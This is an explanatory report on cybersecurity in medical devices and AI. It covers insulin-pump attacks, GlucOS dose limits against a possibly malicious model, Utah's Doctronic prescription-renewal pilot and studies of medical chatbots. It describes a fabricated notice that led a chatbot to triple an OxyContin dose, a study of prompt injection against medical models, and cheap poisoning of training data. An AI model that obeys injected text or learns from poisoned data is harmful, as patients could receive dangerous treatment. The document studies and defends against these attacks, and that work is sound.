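An attack can count as successful in this experiment without being dangerous. Suppose the woman in the earlier example, whose glucose falls by 45 mg/dL for each unit of insulin and whose target is 110, is fasting and has a true glucose of 100. An attack that raises the prediction to 130 and one that raises it to 200 both count as successes. In the first case, the bolus formula adds 0.4 units, which would lower her glucose to about 80. In the second, it adds 2 units, which would lower her glucose to 10 and could kill her.

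The experiment tested only the effect on predictions. It didn't include a pump, a live patient, a maximum dose or a step in which the user approves the dose. The glucose data were recorded, so they couldn't respond to insulin. In real life, an attacker would have to keep up the false readings for an hour or more, while the patient began to sweat and shake and wondered why the monitor showed nothing wrong. A patient who was awake might do a finger-prick test, which the attacker in this experiment couldn't alter.

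The missing safeguards would probably help less than they seem to. A maximum dose high enough for the woman's meals would not block an unneeded correction of 2 units. Asking her to approve the dose wouldn't help much either, because 2 units is the right correction for the false reading on her screen. She would know her glucose only from the device under attack, whereas the Omnipod users knew what they had typed.

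### Teaching software to spot false readings

In a follow-up study, *Learning from the Good Ones* (2025), Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues tried to catch the false readings before the model used them. They trained anomaly detectors, programs that learn what normal data look like and flag anything unusual. They used data from 12 patients, six of them from the earlier study.

A detector of false glucose readings protected some patients poorly when it was trained on everyone's data. If someone's glucose is often high, a false high reading looks much like their usual readings, so the detector misses it. People whose diabetes is already hard to control therefore get the least protection.

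The researchers therefore first measured how badly the attack could affect each patient. At every reading, they calculated

risk = severity × (prediction under attack − normal prediction)²

The severity was set at 64 if the attack turned a low prediction into a high one, 32 if it turned a normal prediction into a high one, and less for other changes. The risk is the severity multiplied by the square of the change in the prediction. Moving a prediction from 90 to 210 mg/dL would therefore give a risk of 32 × 120², or 460,800. Moving it from 65 to 185 mg/dL would give twice the risk for the same size of error, because the original prediction was low.

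The researchers grouped the patients by how this risk varied over time, which gave three less vulnerable patients and nine more vulnerable ones. They then trained the detectors only on data from the three less vulnerable patients. Two measures of how well this worked are recall, the share of false readings that a detector flagged, and precision, the share of flagged readings that were false.

| Detector | Change in recall | Change in precision |
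|---|---|---|
| Compares each reading with its nearest neighbours (kNN) | +27.5% | −5% |
| Draws a boundary around normal data (OneClassSVM) | +16.8% | +7.5% |
| Neural network (MAD-GAN) | None, already 100% | Little or none |

The changes are relative to training on all 12 patients, so a 27.5% increase would raise a recall of 60% to 76.5%. The neural network flagged every false reading whether it was trained on all 12 patients or the chosen three, so it needed only a quarter as much training data. Over ten random draws, training on three patients gave lower recall on average than training on the chosen three, so the improvement didn't come just from using fewer people.

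The study is small and covers one disease and one method of attack. The researchers chose the severity values themselves because they had no access to specialists. They acknowledge that a detector trained on older patients might fail with young ones, and that a patient's risk can change after training.

Precision would be much lower in ordinary use, where genuine readings far outnumber false ones. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of a monitor's 288 daily readings, each wearer would get about three false alarms a day, though they might never be attacked. Elnawawy and colleagues consider false alarms less serious than missed attacks, which is true of a single reading, but frequent false alarms would cause the same problems as the Mobi pump's false blockage alarms.

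### GlucOS: limiting a model that may be malicious

GlucOS, an experimental insulin delivery system from the University of California, Davis, limits how much insulin it delivers in response to a prediction, rather than trying to detect bad predictions. In *GlucOS*, Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues (2024) assume that the predictive model may be malicious and may output any dose.

Their design relies on the observation that, over a long enough period, every correct algorithm should give a patient about the same total insulin, because the patient's food and metabolism determine the need. A good predictive model differs from a cautious one mainly by delivering insulin earlier, before glucose rises. The system can therefore let the model deliver insulin early but limit how far ahead it gets.

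Every five minutes, GlucOS works through these steps:

1. The predictive model proposes a rate of insulin delivery.
2. A much simpler "safe" model proposes its own rate, based only on measured glucose and the insulin already given.
3. The software adds up how far the two have differed over the past three hours.
4. If the predictive model is still within its limit, its rate goes to the pump. Otherwise the software reduces the rate to fit the limit.

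The limit is three hours' worth of the patient's background insulin, or 3 units for the woman who needs 1 unit an hour. If a malicious model called for 10 units an hour while the safe model called for 1, the extra insulin would reach the limit in 20 minutes. Without the limit, the malicious model could deliver 72 extra units over an eight-hour night.

Three extra units could lower her glucose by 135 mg/dL if nothing else changed. But the safe model counts insulin that has not acted yet, so it would order little or none for the next few hours, and the 3 units would replace background insulin she needed anyway. Her glucose could still go low for a while if the insulin acted faster than her body produced glucose. The limit depends on each person's background need, so it also suits a small child. A child who needs 0.1 units an hour would have a limit of 0.3 units.

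GlucOS has two further checks. The first compares every message sent to the pump with the dose the system ordered. If the communication software sent an order for 3 units twice, this check would block the duplicate. The other compares the change in the patient's glucose with the change expected from the insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than expected, the pump pauses. If this continues for two hours, the system alerts the patient and hands over control.

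### How well GlucOS worked

Venugopalan and colleagues tested the dose limit on 21 simulated patients. Their malicious model ordered ten times the right amount of insulin. The results, measured as time in range, were:

| Software in control | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 82.5% |
| Honest predictive model, no limit | 88.4% |
| Honest predictive model, with limit | 86.8% |
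| Malicious model, no limit | 0% |
| Malicious model, with limit | 78.2% |

With an uncompromised model, the limit reduced time in range by less than two percentage points. During an attack that would probably have killed the patients without the limit, glucose control was somewhat worse than usual. But time in range doesn't distinguish high glucose from low, so the 78.2% average doesn't show whether the study met its stated goal of keeping patients below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of the time. The study also tested only extreme attacks, not a model that stayed just within the limit for weeks.

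To test the message check, the researchers attached a real pump to a stuffed animal and altered the communication software so that it added, changed or dropped commands. The check caught every change. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use by one person.

That person, whom the researchers call Bob, had used the full system since November 2023. His time in range was 97.2% in the one week they report with the predictive model, compared with 96.3% before. Over 90 days, the third check detected unexpectedly fast falls in glucose 9% of the time, but the longest spell lasted 65 minutes, so it never handed control back to him. In the week the researchers reviewed with him, exercise explained all the long spells.

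Six students used only an alert that predicts low glucose 15 minutes ahead. Over two months, their time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% (about 39 minutes a day) to 1.6% (about 23 minutes). The study had no comparison group and involved no attacks, so it is better evidence that the alert helps with ordinary lows than that it would stop a hacker.

Writing a mathematical proof that the critical code was correct also helped, because it exposed nine bugs, all in parts that had seemed less important, such as user settings. The Omnipod's faults were in a similar place, the fields where people type their doses.

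GlucOS would not stop the attack that Elnawawy and colleagues studied, because it assumes that the sensor and its readings are genuine. If a false reading were 50 mg/dL too high, the predictive model and the safe model would both calculate too high an insulin dose, so comparing them would not reveal the error. The third check wouldn't help either, because it detects glucose falling too fast, and a false high reading would make glucose seem to fall too little. A complete defence would need both a limit on the model and a way to verify the readings.

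### One patient or every patient

All the pump demonstrations required the attacker to be near the wearer. About one person in 3,000 in the United States and Canada used a OneTouch Ping in 2016, so a hall of 1,000 people would usually have no users in it. An attacker who reached one wearer a day would need 337 years to reach all 122,958 Tandem pumps that were recalled for giving unexpected boluses.

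An attack on a shared system could harm many patients at once. A malicious software update could reach every pump that installs it. Someone who took over a cloud service that calculates doses could alter them for all its users, and a tampered prediction model would affect everyone who relied on it. Elnawawy and colleagues point out that hospitals often collect data from many patients with the same equipment. If an attacker controlled that equipment for long enough, the false data could be used to train a model and harm patients who had never used the equipment.

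These are common-cause failures, like the accidental ones. Having a million users doesn't make a programming mistake more likely, but it may well make a product more attractive to an attacker, because one success achieves more. A staged release is also less reliable against an attack than against an accidental fault, since malicious code could stay inactive until everyone had installed it.

Giving each patient a separate model offers some protection. Elnawawy and colleagues tested such models and found that an attack that nearly always worked on one often failed on another. If all the patients had used the same model, an attacker would have needed to study only that model.

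Of the three barriers that Johnson & Johnson described in 2016, the attacker's need to be close to the patient may now be the most dependable. AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws reduce the expertise an attacker needs, although no documented attack on an insulin pump has involved AI. A cloud service would have less protection than the OneTouch Ping did, because someone could attack it from another country.

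### Synnovis: harm without a wrong dose

The worst documented harm from hacking in health care has come from attacks that shut down systems rather than attacks that altered doses. On 3 June 2024, criminals attacked Synnovis, which runs blood tests for hospitals and GP surgeries in south-east London. They used ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. The laboratories could process only a fraction of their usual tests and had to report results by hand.

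Two hospital trusts, King's College and Guy's and St Thomas', postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. Doctors could not match blood quickly, so they used more type O blood, which is safe for most patients, and the NHS had to appeal for donors. In 2025 King's College Hospital confirmed that a patient had died during the disruption and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing factors.

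The attackers could disrupt care at many sites without tampering with a medical device because the sites all depended on one laboratory company. As with the pumps, the number of patients affected depends greatly on what is counted: thousands had their care delayed, there is no sign that the attackers gave anyone a false result, and the number harmed is harder to establish.

Ransomware is obvious to its victims. Staff at the London hospitals knew that results were missing and could send urgent samples elsewhere. If the attackers had secretly changed one potassium result in fifty instead, doctors would have kept using the results to treat patients. Criminals have less reason to tamper secretly, because they make money by offering to restore a service, which requires the victim to know about the attack.

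Attacks of the first kind are common. The Los Angeles Times' *The Life-or-Death Stakes of Medical Device Cybersecurity* reports that ransomware attacks on health care rose by 30% in 2025, and that more than a fifth of health-care organisations had an attack in the past year that directly affected medical devices. An affected device could simply have gone offline, so the figure doesn't show how often anyone changed a treatment.

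### What US law requires

In December 2022 Congress added section 524B to the law that governs medical devices. It applies to "cyber devices", which contain software and can connect to the internet. Under the FDA's broad interpretation, even a device with only a short-range radio can qualify. To sell a new cyber device, a company must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale, show that it can supply updates, and list all the device's software components. Hospitals can use this list to check which of their devices are affected when a flaw is found in a common component.

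These duties come from section 524B and are binding. The FDA recommends ways to meet them in its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, which replaced a version from June 2025. FedTech's *FDA Tightens Its Medical Device Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) describes these recommendations as stricter requirements that many existing systems can't meet without significant redesign.

The law generally doesn't apply to devices already on the market unless the manufacturer makes a change that needs a new FDA review. Many of those devices came out when companies paid less attention to security. Elnawawy and colleagues examined public documents for 20 of the 521 devices with machine learning that the FDA had authorised by late 2022, before the law took effect. For 11 of them, they found no evidence that the maker had followed any security guideline, though a company may do more than it publishes.

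They also found that companies tended to assess a device alone, without the equipment connected to it. The makers of one program that detects eye disease had checked their own software carefully, but the camera it depended on came with a computer running Windows 7, which had known flaws. Section 524B makes each manufacturer responsible for its own product, so a weakness that arises only when products are used together can still go unexamined.

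### Locked devices and fast repairs

A pump that accepts no updates can't be given a malicious update, but the manufacturer can't fix its software either, which is why Medtronic had to replace its old pumps. Internet updates can deliver a fix within days, but they also give an attacker, or a careless programmer, a way to affect every wearer.

Manufacturers reduce this risk with digital signatures. The company signs each update with a secret key, and the pump installs only software with a valid signature. An attacker can still get around this by stealing the key or tampering with the code before the company signs it. Signatures also don't prevent accidental faults. A signature on the Tandem app that drained its users' batteries would only have shown that the app came from Tandem.

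Releasing a security fix quickly also leaves less time to test it. If criminals already know about a flaw, every week of testing leaves patients exposed. The FDA usually lets companies release a purely security-related fix without reviewing it first, but a rushed fix can stop insulin for thousands of people who were never likely to be attacked. If an attacker can use the flaw only from within 25 feet, the company can test a fix for several weeks. If the flaw is in a cloud service that sets doses, it would be safer to disconnect the service the same day and let the pumps run on their programmed rates while engineers test the repair.

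Some protection should not depend on updates. A pump could limit the total insulin it delivers over several hours. No app, cloud service or remote update could raise this limit, and changing it would require pressing buttons on the pump itself. An attacker who controlled the company's servers then couldn't make the pump exceed the limit.

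## An AI prescription service in Utah and the manipulation of medical chatbots

An attacker needs technical skill, and usually has to be nearby, to make an insulin pump overdose its wearer, but can sometimes manipulate a chatbot with only a well-written lie. Chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on huge collections of text to produce text. A model receives both its operator's instructions and its users' messages as text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by supplying text that makes the model follow his instructions instead of the operator's.

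The danger is greater when a chatbot can act on its answers. In January 2026 it became widely known that Utah had allowed Doctronic, a New York company, to use a chatbot to renew prescriptions, which no other American state had done.

### What Utah agreed to

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* contains the terms. Although the title includes the word "Draft", the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It ran for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year.

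Utah issues prescribing licenses only to people, so its licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or against clinicians who let the AI renew prescriptions under their names without dealing with the patient themselves. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. It did not waive privacy law or a patient's right to sue, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

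The agreement covers 192 drugs. Many are for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, asthma or depression, and the list also includes birth control, blood thinners and vitamins. A renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account, proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The AI reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks that the name on it matches the patient's.
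3. It looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
4. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
5. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If a renewal seems appropriate, it sends the pharmacy a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it passes the case to a doctor.

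The AI is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that an AI issued the renewal and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) gives the price as $4 per renewal.

Doctors check the AI's work in three phases. For the first 250 patients, they review every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, they review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score that the company must reach before moving to the next phase.

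News reports describe the phases differently. According to Becker's Hospital Review, doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. That would be a much stronger test, because the list has nine classes and doctors would therefore check 2,250 prescriptions. If they checked only 250 patients who each renewed one drug, they would see an average of 1.3 cases per drug and could easily miss a fault that affects a single drug.

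Doctronic sends the state a monthly report that includes the numbers of accepted and refused requests, the doctors' agreement rates, complaints, a random sample of cases and any harm it learns about. It will learn of harm only if someone connects an illness with a renewal. The doctor who first prescribed the drug might make that connection, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that this doctor gets no alert about the renewal. The renewal appears in Surescripts, but Doctronic leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

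### The fabricated notice

Mindgard, a British security firm, tested Doctronic's public chatbot in January 2026. The chatbot accepted a notice from a made-up medical authority, then tripled the usual dose of OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, the first report of the test, adds that the chatbot repeated false claims about vaccines and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment.

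Mindgard sells tools for finding such weaknesses, so it benefits from publicity about them. But Doctronic doesn't deny that its chatbot produced the text. Mindgard says it reported the problem on 23 January and got an automated message two days later saying it was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic's support desk closed that report too within two days.

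Doctronic and Utah replied that Mindgard had tested the public chatbot, not the renewal system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Doctronic's co-chief executive Matt Pavelle says the renewal system can only renew what a patient has already been prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. He says a user might get the chatbot to say it would change a prescription, but the chatbot can't alter the code that issues one. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, answered that his firm couldn't prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

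### Which safeguards would have worked

If the renewal system works as Doctronic describes, it would have stopped the OxyContin dose several times over. A less dramatic mistake could get much further. Suppose a patient takes apixaban, a blood thinner on the list, and has recently developed a bleeding ulcer:

| Safeguard | Tripled OxyContin dose | Apixaban for a patient who is bleeding |
|---|---|---|
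| Drug list | Stops it, because the drug isn't listed | Allows it |
| Pharmacy records | Stop it, because the dose doesn't match | Allow it, because drug and dose match |
| AI's questions | Unreliable if the user has misled the AI | Work only if the patient mentions the bleeding and the AI acts on it |
| Doctor's review | Would almost certainly stop it | Works only if the AI's notes mention the bleeding |
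| Pharmacist | Would very probably stop it | Would probably not know about the bleeding |

The first two safeguards are strong only if ordinary code enforces them. If the language model is merely instructed to follow the list, it could be manipulated in the same way as the public chatbot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, mentions "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances, which is consistent with Pavelle's account. The agreement itself forbids drugs not on the list but doesn't specify how the software must block them.

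The weaker safeguards depend on the user's conversation with the AI. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence the AI's medical summary. If the summary leaves out the bleeding, the reviewing doctor sees what looks like an ordinary renewal. The doctor's review is then not independent of the AI, just as the Omnipod's three confirmation screens were not independent of each other. Doctronic also has a second AI that monitors conversations for danger, but text that misleads one language model may mislead another.

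Mindgard's test didn't cover any of this. Utah's published results come from ordinary requests, and they measure whether doctors agree with the AI but not whether someone could persuade it not to refer a case to a doctor.

Few patients have a reason to manipulate the chatbot. Pavelle doubts that there is "a large black market for statins", and someone determined to get a renewal can lie about their symptoms to a doctor or a chatbot. But the drug list also includes a headache remedy containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming, although Utah's status page says the AI will not handle "controlled or addictive substances".

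### What pharmacy records leave out

Pavelle told MedCity News that the system takes the patient's list of drugs from their "medical records". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, identifies the source more precisely as Surescripts, a record of which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. Surescripts doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses or notes from a recent hospital stay. If a hospital doctor told a patient to stop taking a drug last week, the pharmacy record may still show an active prescription.

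The Office considered requiring access to a full health record but decided against it. It argued that many existing renewals rely on no more information than Doctronic would have without one. Pharmacists in most states can issue emergency refills from their own records, and busy clinics often approve requests without looking closely at recent tests. A strict rule would also exclude many people without a regular doctor, who make up about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. The Office instead required Doctronic to recommend that patients share their records or book a free video appointment, and to record why any patients refuse.

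The comparison with existing practice is fair for a single renewal but less so for a system meant to handle thousands. The Office also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other sources of information, such as talking to the patient in person, and that missing records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic treats.

The memorandum is also inconsistent about the drug list. It justifies the softer rule partly on the grounds that the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but later calls for laboratory results before some renewals of listed drugs. For apixaban and two similar drugs, it proposes questions about bleeding, a first supply limited to 30 days, a visit to a doctor at about 90 days, and a doctor's review twice a year after that. For chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. It also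 proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list and barring automatic renewals of short courses of steroids.

The bleeding questions would help the patient in the table if the AI asks them every time. Ordinary code could ensure this by blocking an apixaban prescription until the patient has answered every question. It could also send any "yes" straight to a doctor, so that the language model could not dismiss it.

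The Office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Yet Doctronic had publicised malpractice insurance that held its AI to the same standard as a doctor. The Office wanted the malpractice clause removed and the cap lifted for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later set of slides for the licensing board, lists clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug among the changes to the pilot.

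### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories had learned of the agreement only after the system was in use. They argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without it patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

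The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials pointed out that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal and that other medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. This answers the concern about immediate danger but not the one about the later phases, when most renewals would go out unreviewed. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

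National groups had similar worries. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions made without proper oversight by doctors put patients at risk, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards. Doctors also benefit financially when only they may do certain work. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that the safety concern is valid regardless, and that the FDA would be a better judge than a state commerce department.

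Some critics focused on the evidence. Doctronic had shown Utah its own staff's study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI chose the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. Urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, so the study provides little evidence about whether a patient should stay on a drug taken for years. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch. The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for authorisation.

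Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that renewal by AI could remove a reason for patients to see a doctor, and some doctors use renewal visits to check for other problems. But patients who can't get an appointment may run out of their medicine. The state cites an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, and Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. If renewals by AI prevented even a small share of those deaths, that could justify some risk. Three months into the pilot, Utah had no robust evidence of a benefit because it had scheduled most of the relevant measurements for later phases.

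### The first results

The state published results for the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the sample as small. For every 100 requests, they work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Pass to a doctor (28) | 19 | 9, where the doctor thought the AI too cautious |

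A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and sided with the AI on most of them, which raised the agreement rate from 91% to 97%. The rate could not have fallen, because the second doctor reviewed only those cases. A fairer test would also send a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved, since the second might object to a few.

According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI as often as with each other, which is encouraging for routine requests. However, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI had not asked about bleeding, a reviewer could agree with the renewal and still be wrong. Utah has since started an independent evaluation.

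After about three months, Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In July, Doctronic expected to fully automate refills soon, but in October a doctor still had to approve every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

On 5 October Utah announced three more healthcare pilots. One is a second refill service, from August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that the service will have outside evaluators, better access to health records, and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky to include. Another company, Nolla Health, may use AI to write first-time prescriptions for acne creams.

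Nolla's agreement sets pass marks, which Doctronic's lacks. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that Nolla can move to lighter review only if doctors agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it never misses a patient who should not have the drug. Doctronic's 91% would fail the first test and its 97% would pass, so the result would depend on whether there were one or two reviewers. The second test is more useful for safety because an average can be high even when a few patients get a dangerous drug.

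### Prompt injection in simulated consultations

Mindgard tested one company's chatbot. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, published in JAMA Network Open in December 2025, describes a more systematic experiment on commercial models. The researchers wrote 12 medical scenarios, including requests for opioids and questions about drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. They ran each scenario three times with injected text and three times without it on each of three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 108 conversations of each kind.

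With the injection, the models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 conversations (94.4%). Two of the models did so every time, and the third did so in 30 of its 36 conversations. In the scenarios with the greatest potential for harm, which included thalidomide for a pregnant woman, the attack worked in 33 of 36 conversations. The bad advice persisted into later answers in 75 of the 108 conversations.

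Larger models did little better in a short follow-up test of one pregnancy scenario. The attack worked in all five attempts on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five attempts are too few to estimate a rate, since an attack that works 70% of the time would succeed five times in a row about one time in six. All three models date from 2025 and the companies have since released newer ones, so these figures may not apply to the models patients use now.

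The study involved no patients, so it measured what the models wrote, not what anyone did with it. A patient has no reason to trick a chatbot into giving her thalidomide, so the more realistic danger is that someone else's text gets into her conversation, for example through a web page the chatbot reads or a compromised browser add-on. She would see a confident answer to her question but no sign of the text that caused it.

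### False articles in the training data

An attacker can also interfere earlier, during training, when developers feed a language model more internet text than anyone can read. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues at New York University measured how little false text it takes to do damage.

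Researchers trained their own models on a public collection of text after replacing a small part of it with articles containing false medical claims. In one experiment, they replaced 1 million of the collection's 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, which another AI wrote for about $5. The resulting model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the clean text.

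The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on standard tests of medical knowledge, so a hospital that chose a model by its scores would not have known it was poisoned. The tests cover a broad range of medicine, and the false articles concerned only a few topics.

Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of the passages with harmful content. Their published accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless. The filter doesn't depend on the language model's own knowledge, so poisoning the model doesn't disable the filter.

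The experiment shows that poisoning can work, but it is not evidence that anyone has done it to a medical product. The models were far smaller than commercial ones, and the researchers put the false articles directly into the training data. A real attacker would have to publish the articles and hope that developers collected them and failed to filter them out.

### How far each kind of manipulation spreads

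Axios reported that Mindgard had altered the chatbot's "baseline knowledge", which sounds permanent. In fact, the change lasted for one session, and Pavelle was right that it had no effect on other users. To give 1,000 patients a wrong answer in this way, an attacker would have to get false text into 1,000 conversations. Other kinds of manipulation need to succeed only once:

| What someone alters | Who is affected | What ends it |
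|---|---|---|
| One conversation | That user | Closing the conversation |
| A web page or guideline that the chatbot consults | Every user whose question leads to it | Correcting or blocking the page |
| The operator's instructions to the chatbot | Every user of the service | Restoring the instructions |
| Training data | Users of every product built on the model | Retraining or replacing the model |
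| A model update | Every user, from the day of installation | Going back to the old version |

The last four are common-cause failures, whether someone causes them on purpose or by accident.

A conversation can also have effects after it ends. If the AI wrongly renews a drug, the renewal enters Surescripts, where other doctors may take it as evidence that someone recently judged the drug suitable. That affects only one patient, but Doctronic's plan, which is part of the agreement, includes "feedback loops" that use clinical outcomes to train the AI. If manipulated or mistaken cases got into that training, they could affect the AI's decisions for all patients.

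Updates are probably the more immediate concern. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them. Patients would wait less, but the change could also remove some justified caution. Michelle Mello of Stanford warns in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* that vendors may be able to change a tool significantly after it is in use, with less scrutiny than it first received. Doctronic's review phases are based on the number of patients rather than the software version, so the company could introduce a new version in the third phase without doctors ever having reviewed all of its decisions.

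Suppose the service handles 10,000 renewals a month in that phase, and an update makes it wrongly approve one in every 1,000. Ten patients a month would get a drug they should not have. If doctors reviewed a random 5% of renewals, they would have a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten wrong approvals in the first month, and a 21% chance of seeing none of the 30 by the end of the third. Reviewing every renewal for another 250 patients after each update wouldn't help much with a fault this rare, because there would be a 78% chance that none of the 250 was affected. The doctors would do better to choose cases according to what the update changed, such as every blood-thinner renewal after a change to the questions about bleeding.

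## Testing insulin algorithms on simulated patients before use

Doctors who review a sample of an AI's prescriptions may find a rare fault only after it has affected patients. In an in silico trial, developers look for faults earlier by testing a treatment or algorithm on simulated patients. Developers have long tested insulin dosing this way. The best-known tool is UVA/Padova, a simulator of type 1 diabetes from the universities of Virginia and Padova.

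### How equations make a patient

*Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients* describes the simulator's four parts: a patient, a glucose sensor, a pump and a controller, which is the dosing algorithm under test. The sensor and pump models add realistic errors, so the algorithm doesn't get perfect readings.

The patient is a set of equations for how glucose and insulin move between compartments such as the stomach, the gut and the blood. Each equation has the same basic form:

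change in a compartment = what flows in − what flows out

After a meal, carbohydrate passes from the stomach to the gut and then into the blood as glucose. The liver also releases glucose, and the brain, muscles and other tissues use it. Insulin makes muscle and fat take up more glucose and the liver release less.

Smaoui, Rabasa-Lhoret and Haidar (2020), in *Development platform for artificial pancreas algorithms*, published equations for a different simulator that works on the same principle. It has 13 equations and 15 virtual patients based on clinical data. In one part of the model, insulin passes through two stores under the skin on its way to the blood, and each store loses a fixed fraction k of its contents every minute. If a whole dose enters the first store at once, the share that has reached the blood after t minutes is

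share absorbed = 1 − (1 + kt) × e^(−kt)

If k is 0.02, the patient absorbs 26% of the dose in 50 minutes, 69% in two hours and 95% in four. If k is 0.01 instead, the patient absorbs only 34% in two hours. An algorithm designed for the first patient would underestimate how much insulin the second still had to absorb, and might give another dose too soon.

### A population of 300

Each virtual patient is a list of numbers, including weight and sensitivity to insulin. According to *Synthetic biomedical data generation in support of In Silico Clinical Trials*, these come from a joint distribution, which describes how the numbers vary together. If developers drew each number separately, they might create a small child who needs as much insulin as a large adult.

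The 2008 version had 300 simulated patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. To test an algorithm, a developer connects it to the simulator and chooses the meals. At each step, typically five minutes, the sensor model turns the patient's true glucose into a reading, the algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump model delivers it. The equations then give the patient's glucose at the next step. The developer can compare the readings with the true glucose at every step, which is rarely possible with a real patient.

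Simulating a day takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of methods for monitoring and controlling glucose. At two seconds per patient, one computer could simulate a day for all 300 patients in 10 minutes, or a year in about two and a half days.

### What the FDA accepted in 2008

In 2008 the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials in testing control strategies for automated insulin delivery, according to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*. *In Silico Head-to-Head Comparison of Insulin Glargine 300 U/mL and Insulin Degludec* reports that the acceptance also covered tests of some modified insulins and glucose sensors. The simulator did not replace trials in people, but a developer could go from it to a small, supervised human trial without first testing the algorithm on animals.

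Researchers have compared the simulator with clinical data several times and revised it. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes* explains that in the 2008 and 2013 versions, a simulated patient's sensitivity to insulin stayed the same all day, so the same meal had the same effect at breakfast as at dinner. Many real people need more insulin in the early morning. An algorithm that gave too little insulin at breakfast could therefore have looked adequate in the simulator.

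The 2017 version added these daily changes. Its developers calibrated it with a meal test that used three tracers, which help researchers tell glucose absorbed from food apart from glucose released by the liver. The simulated daily glucose curves closely matched recordings from real glucose monitors. But releasing a new version doesn't update the copies already in use. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* used a commercial version that still assumed constant insulin sensitivity, and lists this as a limit on its conclusions about days with several meals.

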